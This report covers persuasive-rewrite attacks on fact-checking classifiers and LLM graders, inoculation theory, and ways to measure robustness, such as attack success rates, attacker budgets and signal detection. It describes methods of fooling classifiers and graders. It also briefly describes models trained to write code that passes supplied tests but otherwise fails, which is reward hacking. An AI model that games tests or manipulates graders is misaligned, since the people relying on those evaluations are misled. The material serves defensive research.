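# Training AI content classifiers to resist manipulative persuasion

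## Classifiers, persuasive text and the idea of inoculation

A content classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, such as true or false, or allowed or disallowed. Spam filters are the oldest familiar example. Automated fact-checking is a newer one. The system searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages relevant to a claim, then gives the claim and the passages to a classifier, which labels the claim "true" or "false".

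A grader, or LLM judge, has a looser job than a classifier. It is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that scores or ranks texts for quality or correctness. A company that wants to know whether its new customer-service chatbot is better than the old one can have a grader mark thousands of replies overnight. In *Beyond Belief*, a study of how language models handle false information, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models write short narratives about recent events. One of the four then graded every narrative for apparent credibility and for whether people would share it. With topic and event held constant, the grader accepted 90% of the items written as third-person reports and only 45% of those written as instructions to the reader. The form of a text thus had a large effect on the verdict, though some of that gap may be sound judgement, since an instruction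 is an odd thing to share.

A reward model gives answers numerical scores, which developers use to train another model. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to give answers that score higher. A reward model's errors spread further than a grader's because the chatbot learns from them. If a confident tone raises the score of a wrong answer, training pushes the chatbot towards confident wrong answers. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) add in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* that truthfulness competes with helpfulness and style in these scores.

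### Persuasive rewrites

A persuasive rewrite is a version of a text with added rhetoric whose correct label is unchanged. Suppose a town library is closed on Sundays and a notice on its door gives the hours. The claim "The library is open on Sundays" is false. It is still false when rewritten as "Everyone who truly loves books knows that our wonderful library is open on Sundays", which adds only a little flattery and an appeal to what everyone supposedly knows. A classifier that labels the plain sentence "false" and the rewrite "true" has responded to the rhetoric. Rhetoric around a true claim can also lead a classifier to reject it.

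Keeping the label fixed is harder than the library example suggests. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims with 23 techniques from an existing catalogue of propaganda methods. Annotators then judged 690 of the rewrites against the evidence, without seeing the originals. The researchers dropped eight techniques because no more than 80% of their rewrites kept the original verdict. Among the fifteen they retained, fewer than 1.5% of rewrites turned a true claim false or a false claim true. However, a technique could meet both thresholds even if a fair number of its rewrites had become too vague to check. The researchers attribute part of the damage done by the most effective group of techniques, which they call manipulative wording, to its removal of concrete information. A persuasive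 rewrite may therefore remove information as well as add rhetoric, so a classifier's error on a vaguer claim is not necessarily caused by the rhetoric.

Older attacks on classifiers alter the surface of the text. An attacker introduces typos, swaps letters for lookalikes, or replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary, and the model misclassifies the result because it learned from clean text. Leite and colleagues compared their persuasive rewrites with alterations of this kind, neutral paraphrases, and rewrites in casual language, and found that the persuasive versions harmed classifier performance more. The neutral and casual rewrites are the most important comparisons because they also change the whole sentence fluently but add no persuasion.

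A persuasive rewrite differs from an instruction hidden in a text, which tells the classifier directly which verdict to return. A hidden instruction works when a language model fails to separate the text it should judge from the instructions it should follow, and a human reader would ignore it. The rewritten library sentence contains no instruction, and it might work on a human reader too. A persuasive rewrite also differs from a persuasive "jailbreak", in which a user talks a chatbot into producing harmful material, because the aim of the rewrite is to get a wrong label.

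### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. The alteration typically would not change the answer of a careful person with the relevant facts. Examples include an insult that gets past a filter because of a typo and a persuasive rewrite that fools a fact-checking model.

Adversarial training continues the model's training on such inputs. Developers alter a batch of texts, pair each altered text with its correct label, and train the model until it labels them correctly. In the library case, the model would see the plain sentence and the warm sentence, both marked "false". It would also need to see warm sentences that are true, because otherwise the easiest pattern to learn is that warmth means falsehood. With a good mixture, rhetoric stops predicting the label, so the model does better by ignoring it. The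 improved model will usually still have weak spots, so developers may attack it again and repeat the process. This makes the model resistant to alterations like those in the training set, but developers have to test whether the resistance extends further.

Raza and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from their own method, which trains models on labelled falsehoods. They describe adversarial training as hardening a model against the way an input is presented, and note that a model that handles typos well may still endorse a false claim in clean prose. The point is fair for typos but less clear for rhetoric, which is also a matter of presentation. The definition of adversarial training does not limit it to spelling, so training a classifier on persuasive rewrites with their correct labels is adversarial training. If "inoculation" means anything more, the additional meaning has to come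 from the psychological theory.

### McGuire's theory

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, set out inoculation theory in the early 1960s by comparing beliefs to the body's defenses against disease. A vaccine introduces a weakened virus, and the body's reaction protects it when a stronger version arrives. McGuire proposed that, similarly, a person who meets a weak argument against something they believe, and sees it answered, should be better able to resist a strong argument later.

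His first test cases were what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone had considered the arguments against them, such as that people should brush their teeth or that penicillin does good. People have had no practice defending such beliefs, so the beliefs are less secure than they look.

*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016), a review of health campaigns, describes two components of the standard inoculation message. The first is threat, a person's recognition that their present position is vulnerable, which motivates them to prepare a defence. Inoculation messages usually produce it with a forewarning, a notice that a manipulative message may follow, with no example of one. The second component is refutational preemption, which raises and answers some of the arguments the person is likely to meet, giving them material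 for the defence. For example, a message for teenagers who dislike smoking might start by warning them that friends will put pressure on that attitude. It would then quote a friend's likely claim that smoking isn't really so bad and explain why it is wrong.

This design requires an audience that already holds the position worth protecting and a writer who knows some, though not necessarily all, of the arguments opponents will use. McGuire argued that refuting a few arguments would also protect against others that the message never mentioned, and Compton and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis supported him. Researchers call this umbrella protection. It accounts for much of the theory's practical appeal, because without it a message would protect only against the arguments it refuted.

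McGuire also considered giving people more reasons for what they already believe, which he called a supportive defence. He expected this to protect them less than a refuted attack, because it never exposes them to the opposing case. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, builds on this contrast to argue that students learn to distrust a chatbot's errors by encountering them, not by hearing that they exist. This is yet another use of "inoculation", in which people are protected against distortion by AI, and Komissarov presents it as untested.

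The orthodox view, set out in the 2020 article *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, is that the dose should be too weak to change the person's mind but strong enough to trigger defences such as critical thinking. Inoculation messages usually weaken the argument by refuting it, but researchers who work with models use "weakened" in several different senses. Views on the role of threat have also changed. In *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, Compton and van der Linden (2026) accept the finding that more threat does not reliably produce more resistance. They suggest that people need a certain amount of threat to start defending themselves, and that beyond this threshold more threat may not increase resistance.

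The most important change for this report is that psychologists working on misinformation have recently tried to protect people against techniques, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy, whatever the topic, whereas McGuire protected particular beliefs against particular arguments. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, made short YouTube videos for this purpose with a team from Google. He describes them in an extract from his book *Foolproof* (2023), which CREST, a British centre for security research, republished. The video on false dichotomies first warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them. It then shows a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor that anyone who is not with him is his enemy, and explains what is wrong with the reasoning. The example is a mild dose because hardly any viewers have a stake in the quarrel.

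The new target changed how researchers measured success. They had previously tested whether a person still held a belief after it was attacked. Now they tested whether the person could tell manipulative messages from non-manipulative ones, including messages on subjects the video never covered. This version of the theory appealed to people who build classifiers, probably because the new test is a classification task and does not require the classifier to start with a belief to defend, such as the value of toothbrushing.

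### What "inoculation" means in machine learning

Some methods expose the model to false or manipulative text during training. Raza and colleagues fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They mix in false claims from fact-checkers, each labelled as false and paired with a correction, and suggest that this material make up 5–10% of the total. They compare this to training content filters on labelled examples of toxic language. The comparison is apt, but it implies that every ordinary content filter has already been inoculated. Their models are trained to reject or correct falsehoods in conversation rather than to classify texts as true or false, so the results apply only indirectly to content classifiers.

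Other researchers leave the model's parameters unchanged and put the exposure in the prompt, the text the model receives along with its task. Kanaan and colleagues tried a forewarning alone and a prebunk, which is a message given before the attack that combines a warning, a misleading example and its refutation. The prebunk closely follows McGuire's design. The exposure lasts only while the message is in the prompt.

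Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) use the vocabulary of inoculation more freely in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*. A language model first reads an article and decides whether each of five kinds of malicious intent, such as undermining trust in public institutions, is present and why. The model then receives the article again, along with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide such an intent, and judges whether the article is disinformation. The warning stands in for threat and the analysis for refutation. But the model doesn't see a weaker attack first, because the analysis concerns the same article it is judging, which it has already read in full. The method may well help, but it is more like asking someone to think about motives before answering than like a vaccine.

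"Inoculation prompting" is a different method, despite the name. Two papers introduced it in October 2025 to address a common problem, which is that models often pick up unwanted habits from their training data along with useful ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the method with a harmless example. They fine-tuned a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When the researchers added an instruction to every training example saying that the model always speaks Spanish, then removed it for testing, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. They tentatively suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. The model can fit the training data by following the instruction, so there is less pressure on it to speak Spanish in general.

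The other paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applies the idea to faults such as writing code that passes the supplied tests but fails on everything else. The training prompts openly ask for the fault, and the model shows less of it after training. The instructions that most strongly drew out the bad behaviour before training also suppressed it best when used in training. This is a clear difference from McGuire's inoculation, which, like a vaccine, depends on a weak dose.

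Inoculation prompting also addresses a different danger from the one in McGuire's theory. McGuire described how a person learns to resist an outside persuader, while inoculation prompting aims to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait present in its own training data. Tan and colleagues measured what their models wrote, so their results don't show whether those models could recognise manipulation written by someone else. The protection against acquiring the trait is also incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt could still give misaligned answers later under certain system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), including a benign one.

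The two meanings of inoculation have already begun to merge. Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, recommended inoculation prompting to immunise medical chatbots against misinformation. According to HealthExec's report, *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they expect a model trained on false health claims, under an instruction to produce misinformation, to understand misinformation better and so push back against it. They may be right, but Tan and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the instruction makes the model change less and the model gains no new skill of detection. Results for one method are therefore weak evidence for the other, and only pre-exposure, whether by training or in the prompt, tests McGuire's idea in a classifier.

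A test of inoculation has to measure both whether exposure to weak manipulation protects a classifier against strong manipulation and how often the classifier then mislabels honest text. Honest writing is often emotional or urgent, and it often appeals to authority. Flood warnings and charity appeals do all three. A classifier that labelled every text with these features "manipulative" would resist manipulative rhetoric, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

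## How resistance to persuasion is measured

The basic experiment compares a classifier's verdicts on two versions of the same item, one in plain words and one with added rhetoric. Both versions have the same facts and the same correct label, so if the verdict changes, the wording is probably the cause. Comparing propaganda with encyclopedia sentences would work much less well, because they differ in topic, length and difficulty as well as in rhetoric.

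The test is valid only if each rewrite keeps its original label, so people have to check the labels. Leite and colleagues checked 690 rewrites, 450 of which used the fifteen techniques they kept in the study. Of those 450, about 90% still deserved the original verdict, 8% had become unverifiable, and seven now deserved the opposite verdict (1.6%, slightly above the figure in the paper's main text). The samples for single techniques were small. Name-calling was kept with 25 valid rewrites out of thirty, while appeals to urgency were dropped with 24 out of thirty.

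An item's correct label is easier to preserve when the persuasive text sits beside the item instead of inside it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 multimodal graders a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They kept the answer the same and varied the explanation attached to it. The graders saw either no explanation, a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. Because the answer never changes, its correct label is not in doubt, but the design is less like fact-checking, where an attacker rewrites the claim itself.

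The plain justification was an important control. On wrong answers, the persuasive arguments cut the graders' rejection rate by 12.5 percentage points on average, but plain justifications cut it by 12.7, so the drop can't be attributed to persuasion. Cai and colleagues also tested empty explanations, which were worded like explanations but said nothing specific to the question. Graders accepted 10% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" when an empty explanation was attached, and 36–39% when a plausible one was. Some verdicts evidently flip with any change to the prompt, and a test without a neutral version would wrongly attribute those flips to persuasion.

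### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a paired test is the attack success rate. It counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly in their plain form, and gives the share of them that it labels wrongly after the rewrite:

attack success rate = (texts right before the rewrite and wrong after it) ÷ (texts right before the rewrite)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 false claims and 80 of 100 true ones. After an attacker rewrites the claims, the classifier accepts 18 of those 90 false claims as true, so the attack's success rate on false claims is 20%. The classifier also rejects 8 of the 80 true claims as false, a success rate of 10%. Leite and colleagues call the first type of attack evasion and the second sabotage. Across both types, the attack succeeds on 26 of 170 claims, or about 15%.

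Measuring evasion and sabotage separately is useful because a defence can reduce one while increasing the other. A classifier that becomes suspicious of all rhetoric will pass fewer false claims but reject more true ones, and the pooled rate may hardly change. The two also affect different people, since evasion benefits propagandists and sabotage could harm an honest campaigner who writes with feeling.

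Excluding texts that the classifier got wrong before the rewrite separates errors caused by the rewrite from ordinary errors. But a classifier that labels every text "false" never changes its label, so its attack success rate is zero, the best possible score. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on the plain texts as well.

Accuracy can't replace the success rate either. The 14 graders that Cai and colleagues tested rejected far fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, but they also accepted more right answers. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy fell by less than two points. For one grader, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points.

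Successful attacks are easy to count when the system returns a label. When it writes free text, as a chatbot does, a second model often judges whether the attack worked, and that model makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judging model judges 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Its errors are more often false successes for one system and false failures for the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system wrongly appears safer.

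### Random and worst-case attackers

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker chose among the possible rewrites of a claim. A random attacker uses one rewrite without knowing which will work, while a worst-case attacker tries them all on the classifier and keeps the most damaging one. Leite and colleagues use both in their fact-checking experiments, calling the first the Blind attacker and the second the Oracle attacker.

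A worst-case attacker can succeed far more often than a random one even when every rewrite is weak. Suppose there are 15 rewrites of a claim, each with an independent 18% chance of fooling the classifier. A random attacker, who tries one rewrite, succeeds 18% of the time. All 15 rewrites fail with probability 0.82^15, or about 5%, so a worst-case attacker, who needs only one of them to work, succeeds about 95% of the time.

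In practice, the rewrites' outcomes are correlated because they are all versions of one claim. All 15 will probably fail if the evidence against the claim is overwhelming, but most may succeed if the classifier was barely right about the plain version. In the extreme case, every rewrite succeeds for 18% of claims and none succeeds for the rest, so the worst-case attacker does no better than the random one. In a milder case, no rewrite succeeds for half the claims, and each rewrite of the other half has a 36% chance of success. The average success rate is again 18%, but the worst-case attacker succeeds on about half the claims.

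Dependence between techniques can also help the attacker. If different techniques fool the classifier on different claims, so that every claim has two or three rewrites that work, the worst-case attacker always succeeds, even though the average success rate is still 18%. Researchers therefore have to measure the worst case, because the average only places it between 18% and 100%. In one of Leite and colleagues' tests, using the most effective of fifteen rewrites for each claim got 76% of false claims past a classifier that had been given the evidence. If the techniques had succeeded independently at that test's average rate, the expected figure would have been 66%. The result was higher probably partly because a few techniques were much stronger than the rest.

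Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect in attacks on chatbots. As they increased the randomness of a chatbot's output, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 attempts succeeded rose. Attacks that had almost never worked now worked often enough to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

Checking by hand that rewrites keep their original labels is also harder with a worst-case attacker. About 10% of the rewrites Leite and colleagues retained no longer matched their original labels, mostly because they had become too vague to verify. If these errors were independent, nearly 80% of claims would have at least one defective rewrite among their fifteen. An attacker who searches for rewrites the classifier gets "wrong" may well pick a defective one, which then counts as a classifier error even though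 the test item is at fault. A random sample of rewrites is the right check for the random attacker, but for the worst-case attacker annotators should also check the rewrites the search selected.

### How a small budget makes a model look robust

An attacker's budget is the number of attempts the test allows. In a hypothetical test, 10% of rewrites succeed against an untrained classifier and 2% against a trained one. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

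| Rewrites the attacker may try | Success against untrained classifier | Success against trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 15 | 79% | 26% |
| 50 | over 99% | 64% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 98% |

An attacker needed an average of 10 attempts to succeed before the training and 50 after it. Researchers would miss this change if they tested only one attempt limit, because the trained classifier would seem almost immune with a limit of one and practically no better than before with a limit of 200. The increase is a real gain against an attacker who pays for each attempt or risks detection, but a small one against an attacker who can query a copy of the classifier for hours.

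Researchers should therefore report attack success at several budgets, or the number of attempts before the first success. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) let their attacks run for up to 512 search steps. They report the number of steps and warn that weaker budgets can make robustness look misleadingly strong.

Comparing attack success rates between studies is risky when the attacks had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which, for each goal, one attack had 392 attempts and the other had a single scored output after a long search. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The published success rates of 89% and 31% therefore don't show which attack was better.

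### Discrimination and response criterion

Attack success rate suits a classifier that decides whether claims are true. A classifier that flags manipulation, however, can lower its attack success rate simply by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, was designed to detect this kind of bias. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it distinguishes between how well the evidence from two states of the world can be told apart and how cautiously the decision maker responds.

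In a simple model, the classifier gives each text a suspicion score and flags every text that scores above a threshold. The scores of honest texts form one bell curve, and those of manipulative texts form another, further to the right and overlapping the first. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres, so moving the threshold changes c but not d′.

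Researchers can estimate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of manipulative texts that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest texts that it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them for language models, are:

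d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the classifier is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means it flags readily. The sign depends on what counts as the signal. Cai and colleagues treat correct answers as the signal, so a falling c in their results means graders accept more answers.

Suppose a classifier flags 70% of manipulative texts and 10% of honest ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, d′ is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. After training on manipulative examples, the classifier flags 85% and 30%. The z values are now 1.036 and −0.524, so d′ falls to about 1.56 and c to about −0.26. The classifier catches more manipulation than before but is worse at telling manipulative texts from honest ones, so the hit rate alone would make the training look successful.

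Without any training, the old classifier could have done better than the trained version if its threshold had been lowered. With its d′ of 1.81, a threshold that flagged 30% of honest texts would have given it a hit rate of 90%, five percentage points above the trained version. How much the extra false alarms matter also depends on how common manipulation is. If 50 texts in every 1,000 are manipulative, the trained classifier catches seven or eight more of them than the old one and flags 190 more honest texts.

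These figures assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which they may not be. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the version of the theory in which signals vary more than noise. If the scores of manipulative texts spread about one and a half times as widely as those of honest texts, then in the worked case the rates before and after training fit the same pair of curves. Training would then have moved the threshold without changing discrimination. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to determine which account is true.

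A measure called AUC avoids the problem if the classifier gives scores as well as verdicts. Researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under the equal-width assumption, AUC in the worked case goes from about 0.90 to 0.87, though calculating AUC does not require any assumption about the shape of the score distributions. Because AUC does not depend on the chosen threshold, it does not show how the classifier behaves at the threshold in use, so researchers also need to report the criterion or the false-alarm rate.

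If a classifier flags every manipulative text in the test, its hit rate is 100% and d′ becomes infinite. The usual remedy, described in Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, is to replace 100% with (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of texts. A perfect score on 50 texts then counts as 98%, and a perfect score on 500 as 99.8%, so a classifier that is perfect on both tests gets a higher d′ on the longer one. Near-perfect classifiers can therefore be compared fairly by d′ only on tests of the same size.

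Criterion shifts are common enough that researchers should look for them first. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, all three kinds of plausible explanation moved the graders' average criterion by about 0.4 towards acceptance but did not clearly change average d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across 13 models given different standing instructions. In separate analyses of the two measures, the type of instruction accounted for about 29% of the variation in criterion that other factors did not explain, and 8% of the variation in d′. A warning about manipulation is also an instruction, so it may well affect mainly the criterion.

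### What a sound test of pre-exposure needs

A test of whether exposure to manipulation protects a classifier must include honest persuasive text. If all the honest examples are dry, a classifier can reach a high AUC by detecting emotion rather than manipulation. The honest texts should match the manipulative ones in topic, length and warmth, and be about as hard to judge. The first evaluation of Bad News, an online game in which players learn manipulation tactics by using them, did not match its headlines in this way. It found that players became better at telling true headlines from false. But according to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before playing, so the comparison could not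 fairly measure what the game taught.

The test items used before and after exposure should also be equally difficult. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated a later study of the same game, which had used one set of headlines before play and another afterwards. They swapped the sets for half the players and did not find the original improvement in discrimination. Their players were also recruited differently, so the swap may not fully explain the result. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily with a classifier by giving it the same items before and after training, provided that none of them was in the training set.

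Any further training changes a model, so measuring the effect of manipulative examples requires a matched control, which is a model given the same amount of training without those examples. Kanaan and colleagues trained control models only on genuine notices, each paired with the action it asked for. In one of the two models, this alone raised the rate of harmful actions in response to real attacks from 78% to 97%, presumably because every training example ended in compliance. A developer deciding which model to deploy will care about the comparison with the untrained model, but a researcher needs the control to find out whether exposure to manipulation caused the change. When the exposure is a message in the prompt, the control is an unrelated message of the same length.

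Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe can produce classifiers with different weaknesses. Testing one trained model on a thousand items gives a precise estimate for that model but doesn't show whether another run would produce the same result. Kanaan and colleagues trained each version three times, and in one condition the apparent benefit varied so much between runs that they could not rule out that there was no benefit. Three runs is a small number, but a single run would not have revealed this variation.

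Researchers should then test the classifier on techniques, topics and attack generators that were absent from training, preferably holding out each of the three separately. A classifier trained on flattery and false dichotomies may recognise those two techniques but miss scapegoating. If all the manipulative examples concerned vaccines, it may treat the topic itself as a sign of manipulation. The generator, the language model that produces the rewrites, is the easiest to overlook. Each model tends to repeat certain phrases, and a classifier can learn to detect those instead of manipulation. Leite and colleagues found that rewrites from two different generators did almost the same damage to the performance of a classifier trained on ordinary claims. This does not establish whether a defence trained on one generator's rewrites would work against the other's.

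An adaptive attacker changes tactics in response to the defence. Suppose researchers search for the rewrites that most damage the old classifier, train a new one, and test it on the same rewrites. This test unfairly favours the new classifier, because nobody has searched for its weak points. Researchers have to repeat the search against the new classifier, with the same budget and with freedom to change style. If training has made excited language less effective against the classifier, an attacker can switch to dry, official language.

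The last requirement is a later retest, because developers keep training deployed models for other purposes and each round may weaken the protection. If the protection is a message in the prompt, the retest should come after a long stretch of other material. Kanaan and colleagues measured only immediate effects and did not test an adaptive attacker. In every test, including the retest, the model should do only the task it will have in use, because Kanaan and colleagues also found that first asking a model to rate a message's credibility changes what it does next.

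## Tests of classifiers and graders without special training

Developers usually train fact-checking classifiers on plainly worded claims. Leite and colleagues tested how well such classifiers judge the same claims after they have been rewritten to be persuasive. They used about 14,000 test claims from two public collections based on Wikipedia. FEVER contains short claims, around eight words long, which one or two sentences of evidence usually settle. FEVEROUS claims are three times as long and need about four pieces of evidence each, some of them from tables and lists. The researchers left out claims that the evidence could not settle. True and false claims were about equally common in the test sets, so random guessing would score about 50%.

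The researchers trained three language models as classifiers. RoBERTa-base is a small model from 2019 that researchers often use for fact-checking. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are chatbot models with eight and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a chatbot. One version of each classifier received only the claim, so it had to rely on the wording and on whatever the model had learned about the world before this training. The other version also received the correct Wikipedia passages, like a fact-checking system whose search always finds the right evidence.

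Another small language model then rewrote every test claim using each of the 15 techniques that had passed the human label check. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the original claims, on claims altered in two of the older ways, and on the persuasive rewrites.

| Version of the claims | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
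| Original | 81.4% | 94.3% | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 75.7% | 91.2% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| Synonyms swapped in | 75.5% | 84.5% | 62.9% | 85.7% |
| Persuasive, random attacker | 68.2% | 76.4% | 57.5% | 72.6% |
| Persuasive, worst-case attacker | 4.3% | 16.4% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

Against the random attacker, RoBERTa lost 17.9 points on FEVER and 16.8 on FEVEROUS even though it had the correct evidence. With evidence, Llama and Mistral lost about 14 and 15 points on FEVER. Without evidence, Llama lost 20.5 points on FEVER, although the paper's text gives 13.2 as the maximum for that setting.

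The neutral paraphrase, which the same language model wrote, lowered RoBERTa's score on FEVER with evidence by only 3.1 points, so ordinary rewording explains little of the damage. Synonym substitution was the most harmful of the older alterations in that test, lowering the score by 9.8 points. On FEVEROUS it lowered the score by 3.7. The gap between synonym substitution and persuasion is narrower for Llama, whose score on FEVER with evidence fell 8.8 points with synonyms and 14.2 with persuasion.

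The worst-case attacker, which could choose among fifteen rewrites of each claim, reduced all three classifiers to 4.4% accuracy or less when they saw only the claim. When they also saw evidence, accuracy was 13–16% on FEVER and 22–35% on FEVEROUS. Each older alteration had only one version, and Leite and colleagues report no similar search over fifteen neutral paraphrases. The results therefore show how much a persistent attacker can lower accuracy, but not how much of that drop is due to persuasion.

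A classifier trained on FEVER might misjudge text in any style that FEVER lacks. To test whether this caused the weakness, the researchers also had Llama-3-8B do the task with only an instruction and no training on FEVER or FEVEROUS. On FEVER with evidence, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.1% against the random attacker and to 15.3% against the worst-case attacker, much like the trained version's. On FEVEROUS, the worst-case attacker reduced its accuracy to 14.6%, well below the trained version's 35.4%. Narrow training is therefore probably not the main cause of the weakness.

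### Why correct evidence did not remove the effect

Evidence did help RoBERTa with false claims. On FEVER, the random attacker got 31% of them past the claim-only version and 7% past the version with evidence. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 32% and 4%. These results would be encouraging if the only worry were propaganda getting through and the attacker had one try.

For true claims, by contrast, the attack succeeded more often when the classifier had evidence. Of the true FEVER claims that RoBERTa accepted before the attack, the random attacker made it reject 22% without evidence and 39% with evidence. On FEVEROUS the rate rose from 30% to 45%. If RoBERTa was about equally accurate on true and false claims before the attack, then rejected true claims made up roughly 85% of its new errors on FEVER with evidence and more than 90% on FEVEROUS, and so account for most of the 17.9-point loss.

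A likely reason is that a classifier given evidence passages learns to compare the claim with them. A persuasive rewrite of a true claim adds material that an encyclopedia wouldn't confirm, such as an appeal to patriotism, or drops details that the passages would have matched. Leite and colleagues suggest that this mismatch makes the classifier more likely to answer "false".

The design of the test may have added to the problem. Annotators judged that about 8% of the retained rewrites had become unverifiable, but the classifier could only answer "true" or "false". For a true claim that has become vague, "false" may be the closest available label to "the evidence doesn't support this", and a system with a third option might do better. Unverifiable rewrites may also help explain why the worst-case attacker could get RoBERTa to reject nearly every true claim, even with evidence.

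The classifier became stricter and also worse at telling rewritten true claims from rewritten false ones. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.98 to 0.86 on FEVER with evidence and from 0.96 to 0.87 on FEVEROUS, so no single change of threshold would have restored the original performance.

The false claims that got past classifiers despite the evidence often did so because rewriting had removed detail. A source that gives a number clearly contradicts a claim that gives a different one, but the contradiction is less clear if the claim gives no number. When RoBERTa had evidence, vague rewrites got 38% of false claims past it on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. Leite and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the richer evidence in FEVEROUS, which is plausible, but FEVEROUS claims are also longer, so a vague rewrite may leave more of the original detail in place. Vague claims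 are difficult for human fact-checkers too, who disagreed substantially about them in earlier research that Leite and colleagues cite.

Techniques that attack someone's reputation or change the subject fooled the classifier on at most 4% of false claims when it had evidence. Without evidence, several of these techniques fooled it on more than 20%. They leave the central fact mostly intact, so the classifier can still check it.

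### What happened to the search for evidence

A working system has to find the passages itself, typically by using the claim as the search query, so a persuasive rewrite of the claim also changes the query. Leite and colleagues tested two search methods. BM25 matches keywords and is still common in fact-checking systems. Contriever converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares those lists, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words.

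The researchers measured how much of the correct evidence appeared among the top five results. Against the random attacker, BM25's share fell by 17.4 points on FEVER and 15.9 on FEVEROUS. Typos, the most harmful of the older, cruder alterations, lowered it by 10.6 and 2.4 points. Contriever's share fell less under persuasion, by 8.0 and 12.1 points, and on FEVER the drop was no larger than that caused by the worst of the older alterations. The worst-case attacker left at most 9% of the correct evidence in the top five for either method.

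Vague rewrites again did the most damage. They reduced BM25's share by more than 50 points on both collections, because a query without names, dates or numbers gives a search engine little to match. Other techniques harmed only one stage. Repeating words from the claim, for example, hardly affected the search, since the important words were still there, but it fooled the classifier fairly often.

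Leite and colleagues conclude that persuasion can make the whole fact-checking process fail. But they tested the search and the classifier separately, and never gave the classifier the passages the search had found for a rewritten claim. A complete system could do worse than either test suggests, because it would judge a harder claim with the wrong evidence. It could also do better if it first reduced each claim to its factual core and searched for that.

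### Scores from graders

A grader often has only the answer and its own ability to judge it, whereas a fact-checking classifier has evidence to compare with the claim. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive language inflated the scores of wrong mathematics solutions for all 14 graders they tested, by up to 8%, and that larger models were not reliably less susceptible.

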